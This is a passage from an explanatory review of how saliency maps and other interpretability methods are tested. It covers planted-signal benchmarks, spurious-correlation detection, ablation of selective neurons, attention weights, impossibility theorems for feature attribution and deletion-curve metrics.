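A faithful method should give the object's pixels higher scores in the object network than in the scene network. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

For finer control, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, then two, up to all ten, and trained a new scene network each time. The dog identifies bamboo forests if it appears only in that class, but is useless if it appears in every class. When dogs appeared in up to six classes, removing them lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more classes, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this pattern closely, whereas those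 of the other saliency methods changed much less. Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges regardless of how many classes contained dogs.

They also compared images with and without the object, using only the scene network. They expected the object to get lower scores than the scenery it covers, and the gradient and Grad-CAM met this expectation most often. The gradient had done poorly in the comparison between networks, so the ranking of methods depends on which comparison is used. The expectation is also debatable. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% without the objects, which suggests that the objects had been interfering with its classifications. A map that highlights an object may therefore be right about what influenced the output, even though the object didn't help the network classify the scene.

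### Backgrounds that give the label away

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted the kind of fault that developers hope saliency maps will reveal. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly without an animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds.

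Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask that puts all the importance on the background. For 13 methods, the SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, variants of SmoothGrad that square the scores or take their variance, got 0.06 and 0.08. A second mask weighted the first by each method's own map of the background without an animal. With this mask, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the variance method rose from 0.08 to the highest score. Adebayo and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that the maps identify the planted background. But the second mask compares each method partly with itself, so a method that ignored the network and traced the bamboo stems might also score well.

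The first mask has a different problem. The 97% accuracy shows that the network can get the answer right from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. A map that highlights the dog as well as the bamboo could therefore be correct.

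Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps can expose mislabelled training images. They flipped 10% of the labels, then compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained on its correct label and the other on the wrong label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would be little help in finding the errors. One would expect this if the network memorises a wrong label from the same pixels it would otherwise use for the right one.

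They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
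| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants who rated the model with planted backgrounds said the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's. Participants rejected the model trained on mislabelled data more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model whose top layer had random weights and one that had not been trained on the breeds in question.

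The lower ratings for planted backgrounds suggest that gradient and SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, but the reported results include no group that saw only the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues also note that participants may have relied on the predictions because the task was naming dog breeds. People who can't judge the predictions themselves, as with an unfamiliar medical scan, might use the maps more.

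### Making the planted signal necessary

Zhou and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a network uses the planted signal, so they first made the natural features less useful. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the natural features then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

With *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, as in the label-randomisation test, and *p\** is 50%. The next step is to alter the images that now carry one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network whose accuracy is well above *p\** must be using the alteration. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 random test labels correctly is below one in 10⁴³.

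Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution in their maps should lie in the altered area, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in altered areas that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

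They count the areas of all possible alterations, including alterations absent from the image being explained. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A network could recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top, and a faithful map would then highlight the empty top edge. Earlier benchmarks often counted such a map as wrong.

Even so, 100% may be too high a standard. A network may recognise a brightened patch by comparing it with the surrounding pixels. It may also have memorised some of the randomly labelled birds, which would give pixels outside the patch a real influence on the output without improving accuracy. It is hard to say how much of SHAP's missing 31% these effects explain.

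### Rules that combine several features

Natural predictions may depend on combinations of features. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, therefore planted whole rules. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 × 64 pixels that contain white objects at random positions: the letter A or B, a large box and a small box. Any of these can be missing, which gives 12 combinations. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. One of the complex rules works like this:

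- If both boxes are present, the label is 1.
- If only the large box is present, the label is 0.
- If the large box is missing, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

Kim and colleagues tested each network on every combination separately. Some combinations differ by a single object, so comparing results on them shows which objects change the prediction. Accuracy was at least 90% on every combination and usually close to 100%.

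A map counted as successful if more than half of its total attribution lay on the relevant objects. Under the two simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Under the five complex rules, only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination, and only for the rule that requires both boxes.

The black background may explain part of the ranking. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels, so if the other pixels have scores one fortieth as large, the box gets only half of the total. Unlike the plain gradient, gradient times input avoids this problem because it gives every black pixel a score of zero. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell well below half, even under the simple rules.

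Under the complex rule above, 13 of 15 methods did worst on images with the large box and the letter B. The label there is 0, and replacing B with A would not change it, so Kim and colleagues treat the letter as irrelevant. Some definitions of importance, such as the Shapley value, would still give the letter some credit. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for an empty image, which the training data do not include. Adding the letter first raises the output to 1, and adding it after the box changes nothing, so its Shapley score is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The box lowers the output by 0.5 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its score is −0.75. The box should therefore get three times as much credit as the letter, but most of the methods put more on the letter, so they are wrong under this definition too.

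### Signals that the user does not know about

Researchers who plant a signal know where to look for it, but a developer with a faulty model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They attached one of three signals to a single class *j*: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To verify that a network *f* relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

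$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big]$$

They counted a network as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. Then, for images with the tag, they measured the SSIM between each saliency map and a mask that highlights only the tag.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
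|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when a network relies on it, but they also highlight it considerably when the network ignores it. For dogs, the difference is at most 0.07, and the gradient map resembles the mask more closely for the normal network. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on it. With the blurred background, all the methods had difficulty showing the reliance at all.

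Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of network on ordinary images, to imitate a developer who has no images with the signal. For hands, the SSIM was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But a developer can use this difference only if they have a sound network for comparison.

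Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that saliency maps do contain evidence of the fault, but people fail to notice this evidence. For each of three planted signals, they trained 200 networks on simple synthetic shapes, 100 that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from unseen networks, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. For images from the affected class that did not contain the signal, its accuracy was between 84% and 90%.

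However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks labelled as faulty or sound, and all the faulty ones had the same planted signal. A developer with one suspicious model has no such set of labelled networks. Cardozo and colleagues make a stronger point about the SSIM scores with a toy example, in which maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct mask and ideal maps scored 1.000. A high similarity score can therefore be nearly meaningless without a random control for comparison.

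The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues also included a user study with 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. The control group gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5, which meant they would recommend it. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps were undecided, with a median of 3, whether or not they had heard that spurious signals might be present. The only group to reject the model, with a median of 2, was the one that knew about possible spurious signals and used TCAV. This method measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses.

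Someone who already suspects a particular signal can test for it more directly by adding it to some images and checking whether the predictions change, as the spurious score does. A map is a poor substitute because, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), a positive attribution score does not in general imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to it. These theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients. Maps would be most useful when nobody yet suspects a signal, but no explanation method led the uninformed participants in the 2022 user study to reject the faulty model.

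### From planted signals to natural ones

A pasted dog or a hospital tag is simpler than much of what networks learn from natural photographs, so the results may not transfer. Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on their images may still fail on real ones, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones too. In SMERF, the methods did worse on stadium photographs than on black backgrounds, which supports this argument.

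However, how easy a test is depends on the method and the measure. The plain gradient failed on SMERF's black images but was among the best at avoiding false positives on Yang and Kim's more natural photographs. SMERF measures the share of the whole map that falls on the right object, while Yang and Kim compare one region with and without the pasted object. So failing one test predicts failure only on tests of similar questions. The failure also has to be real, which is uncertain when the network may have used something outside the mask, as with the birds and dogs.

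These studies date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly used convolutional networks, so they provide little direct evidence about today's vision transformers or large language models. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar 2021 experiment on text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, in which the best method depended on the task, the dataset and the planted signal. The artificial tables of AGOP-IxG are more recent, but even less like natural data.

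Success on planted signals may be less likely to transfer to real shortcuts than failure. A tag has sharp edges in a fixed place, so even a method that mostly traces edges will highlight it. Some shortcuts researchers have found in real networks, such as skin tone, image texture and the type of X-ray scanner, have no clear outline. They are less like the tag than like the blurred background, which the methods struggled to reveal.

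## Why agreement with another measure is weaker evidence than an intervention

Researchers often accept an explanation because it agrees with another measure, such as human annotations, a different saliency method, the model's attention weights, or the class a neuron responds to. Correlational validation checks for this agreement without changing the model or the input. Causal validation changes the parts of the model or input that are important according to the explanation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Agreement is weaker evidence because an explanation can agree with another measure and still be wrong about the model.

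### What else can produce agreement

In a transformer, attention weights set how much each position in the input contributes to the next layer's value at another position. The table lists four common kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | What people infer | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The map covers the area that people marked | The network uses the same evidence as people | The map traces edges, and the marked objects have clear edges |
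| Two saliency methods give similar maps | Both maps are right | Both methods multiply by the image, or their formulas are nearly the same |
| The map matches the attention weights | The model relies on those words | Both single out the same conspicuous words, which later layers may ignore |
| A neuron is active mainly for one class | The network uses the neuron to recognise that class | Later layers may ignore the neuron, or other neurons may carry the same information |

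It is especially easy to over-trust a saliency map that overlaps with human annotations. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that gradient-based maps tend to trace edges that also stand out to people, so a map can look right whatever the network does. They cite two studies of whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. One found no improvement, and the other found only a weak one.

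Agreement between saliency methods is weaker evidence the more the methods have in common, as with LRP and gradient times input. Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong either, since they gave different scores for the two-input linear model even though none was mistaken.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose a model has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*. Each is 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half, and the two are equal in 95% of cases. The model's output *y* equals *x₁*.

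| *x₁* | *x₂* | Share of the data | Output | Output after flipping *x₂* | Output after flipping *x₁* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For balanced binary variables, the correlation is twice the rate of agreement minus one. The correlation between *x₂* and the output is therefore 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. An explanation that attributed the output entirely to *x₂* would look well supported, even though flipping *x₂* alone never changes the output.

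An observer could still find the right answer from the last two rows, where the inputs differ and the output always equals *x₁*. But if the inputs agreed in every case, an observer could not tell which one the output depended on, however many cases they saw. Photographs are closer to the second situation, because thousands of features vary together and cases where they differ may be rare or missing.

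Interventions can mislead too, because changing one feature may have no effect even when the model uses it. Suppose a model returns the larger of two inputs, and both are 1. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, although the output depends on both.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to check whether researchers' evidence supports their claims about language models. Its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

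| Level | Question | In the two-input example | What the evidence supports in the refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A vary with B? | When *x₂* is 1, the output is 1 in 95% of cases | Someone can predict refusals from the activations in a layer |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | After someone sets *x₂* to 1, the output is 1 in 50% of cases | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested |
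| Counterfactual | Would this output have been different if A had been? | For the input (1, 1), the output would still be 1 if *x₂* had been 0 | On this prompt, the change would have caused a refusal |

Pearl's notation separates the first two levels by writing *do* for an intervention:

$$P(y=1\mid x_2=1)=0.95,\qquad P(y=1\mid do(x_2=1))=0.5$$

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. The result of an intervention may not support a counterfactual claim, because interventions often measure an average effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 half of the time whether *x₁* is set to 0 or 1, so the average effect of *x₁* is zero. But flipping *x₁* would reverse the output for every pair of inputs.

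Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which quantity would answer their question, then compare it with the quantity their experiment measured. If a small classifier, called a probe, can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Likewise, if changing some components changes the behaviour, this doesn't show that they are the only mechanism behind it.

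In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study inferred the level of each claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers use these words loosely, so the study is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable seems too strong for individual activations. A researcher can rerun a network with the same input, weights and random seed, change one activation, and recompute everything that depends on it. This gives the counterfactual output directly. The problem is much harder for a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change and which to hold fixed.

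The weight-randomisation test intervenes on the weights and measures the effect on the saliency map, but readers of the map usually want to know whether a pixel affects the class score. Suppose a method ranked the pixels correctly. Reversing its rankings in the maps from both before and after randomisation would leave the correlation between them unchanged, so the test could not distinguish the correct method from the reversed one.

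### Neurons that respond to one class

A neuron that is active mainly for one class looks as if it must help to recognise that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this idea with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its mean activation over all other classes. A unit with a mean of 9 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.8. In convolutional networks, a "unit" means a whole feature map.

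They then ablated one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero and measured how much the network's loss on test data rose. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 for a network trained on MNIST, and −0.428 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

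The correlation of −0.428 is partly due to depth. Units in later layers were more selective, and ablating them did less damage, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity had no effect within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, the negative relationship came mostly from early layers and later layers showed none, so selectivity was still a poor guide to a unit's importance.

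The result also depends on what researchers measure after the ablation. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

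They confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found it predicts the largest drop in any single class quite well. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in some class when ablated. The largest of 365 noisy changes will tend to be above zero by chance, so this measure exaggerates small effects. Chance is a poor explanation for the larger drops, because the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. For instance, ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on that class by 50 points.

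Ablation has another limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to avoid. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, and it can miss information that several units share. They therefore changed the training objective:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\times\text{mean selectivity}$$

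Training minimises the loss, so a negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive *α* encourages it. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting. A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, gave these results:

| Training | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*α* = 0) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Against selectivity (*α* = −1) | 0.22 | 53.60% |

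At *α* = −3, mean selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested.

A network could have satisfied the new objective by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. But the extra term in the loss affects everything the network learns, so the gain in accuracy may not come from lower selectivity itself.

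The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with very little selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The bed unit made a difference to the network that contained it, even if another network could learn to recognise bedrooms without one. Selectivity may also matter at a particular stage of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it was important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

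### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Saliency maps are often used to explain agents that learn to play video games by trial and error. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about such agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

Most saliency methods for these agents change pixels, for example by blurring a patch, which can produce a picture that never occurs in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the game's state directly. They could move a wall or an enemy and let the game draw the new picture. They used this to test three hypotheses suggested by saliency maps.

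In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. The researchers reasoned that if it had, the tunnel should stay about as salient when they shifted it sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

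This shows that the map depended on the tunnel's location. It doesn't settle whether the agent aimed at tunnels, because the outcome measured was again the saliency map, not the paddle's movement. An agent that aimed only at tunnels on the right would fit the results.

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, and the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers reset the displayed score, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.041 to 0.274.

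The score was arguably important, as the saliency maps indicated, because changing it affected how well the agent played. However, an unfamiliar score might also disrupt an agent that doesn't normally use it. The maps could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes would do the most harm.

Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they came close to the player. But in 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for all five enemies, ranging from −0.298 to 0.119. Only two of the correlations were statistically significant, and they had opposite signs. When the researchers intervened by moving the enemies, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

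The observations alone were nearly enough to reject the third hypothesis. Atrey and colleagues note that a causal effect almost always produces some correlation, so a missing correlation can rule out a claim without an intervention. There are rare exceptions, such as the model that outputs 1 when its inputs differ. The intervention was also less precise than it looks. For one enemy, the estimated effect of distance was −0.008 from observation and −0.011 from intervention, but only the observational estimate was significant. Still, an effect that small would hardly justify saying that the agent watches nearby enemies.

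### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

Many people read a saliency score as predicting the result of an intervention, namely how the output would change if the feature changed. One study of clinical trials concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how long patients survived. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite this example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and prove that such conclusions may be no more reliable than guessing when the method satisfies both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

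Since completeness makes the scores add up to the change in output from the reference, the two axioms together fix the scores of any model that is a sum of this kind. If *fⱼ* is the function for feature *j*, its score with a single reference *x′* is

$$E_j = f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$$

The score depends on the function's values at two points and says nothing about its slope at either. For an input of 2 and a reference of 0, consider four functions that a small ReLU network can compute:

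| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, *x*) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| 3 max(0, *x*) − 4 max(0, *x* − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| 2 max(0, *x*) − 2 max(0, *x* − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Someone who sees a score of 2 cannot tell the first three functions apart. Suppose a rule answers "falls" with probability *p* whenever the score is 2. It is right about the second function with probability *p* and about the first with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and answered "falls" with the same probability. No rule that uses only the score can do better on both functions.

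The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For any two ways a model might behave near the input, there are two models, one behaving each way, that have identical scores. Models can also have different scores but behave identically near the input, because they differ only far away, at the reference.

The proof assumes that part of the reference data lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. This usually holds, since a black image is far from most photographs. The proof also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include many piecewise linear functions, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. The problem disappears for a linear model because its slope is the same everywhere.

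This is a worst-case result. A developer's actual network may not bend between the reference and the input, and its scores may then give the right impression, but the developer can't tell from the scores whether this is so. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

It is a mistake to use a difference from the reference to predict the effect of a small change. The plain gradient is more reliable for tiny changes, and for larger ones the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly with the feature altered. For the second function in the table, a single run at 2.1 gives an output of 1.9, which is enough to show that the output falls.

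### From vague hypotheses to testable ones

An intervention is useful only if someone has predicted its effect. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos take four steps to improve a hypothesis about neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves.

1. **Very weak:** Such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
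2. **Weak:** If selectivity for features is important, we should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but a few selective neurons may exist by chance, and finding them doesn't show that the network uses them.
3. **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This predicts the result of an intervention.
4. **Strong:** Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, ablating a combination that responds to curves should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

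The last version predicts the location and size of the damage, and includes a rival hypothesis with a different prediction. The bed unit shows why location matters, since a test of overall accuracy would have missed nearly all of the damage.

Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove something, so they mainly test necessity. A test of sufficiency would keep the selective neurons and remove the rest. The comparison also needs a random control, because ablating a combination may do more damage simply by disturbing more of the network, whether or not the combination responds to curves.

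The same steps work for saliency maps. For the classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow, the hypothesis "the network looks at snow" is too vague to test, and a map that highlights snow gives it only correlational support. A stronger hypothesis is that replacing the snow with grass will lower the wolf score more than altering a random area of the same size. If the network relies on the animal instead, replacing the wolf with a husky in the same snow should lower the score more than replacing the snow.

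### Attention weights and the case for correlation

Each attention head in a transformer multiplies the values from different positions by its attention weights and adds up the results:

$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

The weight *aᵢ* on position *i* is not a reliable measure of the importance of the word there, because different weights can produce the same output. For example, if the values for three words are 2, 2 and −1, the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) highlight different words, but both give an output of 1.7, so nothing downstream changes. A word with a large weight also contributes nothing if its value is zero.

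Researchers have long disputed whether attention explains a model's output. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, cite 2019 work by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith as showing that models rarely need one specific attention pattern to perform well. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test must take the whole model into account. Their objection has force, because even if other attention weights would give the same output, the actual weights may still have helped produce it.

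Li and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether attention patterns can predict what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, two rules always gave the same answer:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many closing as opening parentheses.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened.

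The string "())(" distinguishes the rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The researchers kept such strings out of training, then used them to test which rule each model had learned. All the models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary data, but they differed on these strings.

Some attention heads distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which breaks the nesting rule. Models with a head that did this on ordinary data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models.

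To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers made every head spread its attention equally over all earlier symbols. The result depended on the type of head a model had. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the offending positions, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. Sign-matching heads attend more to the offending positions only if the string ends with too many closing parentheses, and to the other positions otherwise. Models with these heads followed the rule more after the ablation. Sign-matching heads were by far the more common type, so the attention pattern that usually predicted the rule made models follow it less.

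A correlation like this can still be useful. Li and colleagues compare their approach with genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor could use a patient's hair colour to anticipate their response to a drug, even though dyeing the hair would not change that response. In the transformers, the training that led to the nesting rule may have produced the sign-matching heads as a side effect.

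They also give reasons not to trust ablation too much. Equal attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on the new strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. An ablation that does nothing on familiar data may therefore have a large effect on other data, perhaps because other parts of the network can compensate only on familiar data. Interventions can also have side effects. In biology, editing a gene with CRISPR can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive the experiment may be unusual.

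These arguments support using correlational evidence for forecasting, where the claim is only that one thing predicts another. The forecasts here were based on hundreds of small models whose rules the researchers could check. A developer with one large model has no similar set of models to learn from, and a correlation found in one family of models may not hold after training changes.

Saliency maps could meet the same standard. If agreement with human annotations predicted which networks remain accurate on new photographs, it would be useful even if the maps were unfaithful. But a developer could not learn from it what to change. Someone who strengthened the sign-matching heads, assuming they supported the nesting rule, might well have made the models worse at it.

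## Deleting the inputs a map calls important

The most direct causal check on a saliency map is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and record how far the model's output falls. If the map correctly identifies the inputs that matter, the output should fall quickly. The result also depends on which features researchers remove together and how they combine the outputs into a single score, and two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders.

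### Removing features in order

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the deletion test for photographs:

1. Rank the regions of the image from the highest saliency score to the lowest.
2. Replace the pixels in the top region and record the class score.
3. Replace the next region too, without restoring the first, and continue for *L* steps.
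4. Summarise the resulting curve in one number.

Their summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* removals, then for one image

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(S(x)-S(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

A high AOPC means that the class score fell early. Each of the 100 steps filled one region of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, changing 15.7% of the image in total. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP had the highest AOPC. DeconvNet, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, came second. The gradient came last, and on one collection it did worse than removing regions in random order.

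The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so a poor result in a test that replaces whole regions doesn't mean it was miscalculated. Samek and colleagues also point out that the gradient did badly on a different collection of photographs from the one used to train the classifier.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use the height of the curve itself, and add a second test that runs in the other direction. It starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If *x*₍ₖ₎ is the image with only the top *k* features restored, the two scores are approximately

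$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}S(x^{(k)}),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}S(x_{(k)})$$

Strictly, each score is the area under its curve, which is close to the mean when there are many steps. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

### Why the curve needs a random control

Suppose a model with four features computes *S(x)* = 3*x₁* + 2*x₂* + *x₃* + 0*x₄*, and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1). Deleting a feature means setting it to zero.

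| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion score | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: *x₁*, *x₂*, *x₃*, *x₄* | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reversed: *x₄*, *x₃*, *x₂*, *x₁* | 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random, average of all 24 orders | 6, 4.5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Every deletion order produces a curve that falls from 6 to 0, so a falling curve is not evidence for a map. A deletion score of 2.8 is barely better than chance here, which the score alone doesn't show. A single random order is a poor control because it has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the perfect score of 2.0. A fair comparison uses the average score over many random orders, on the same model and images.

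The results of a deletion test depend on the images used. Samek and colleagues found that the methods beat random order by much less on photographs of places than on photographs of objects. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so removing any part of it weakens the prediction somewhat.

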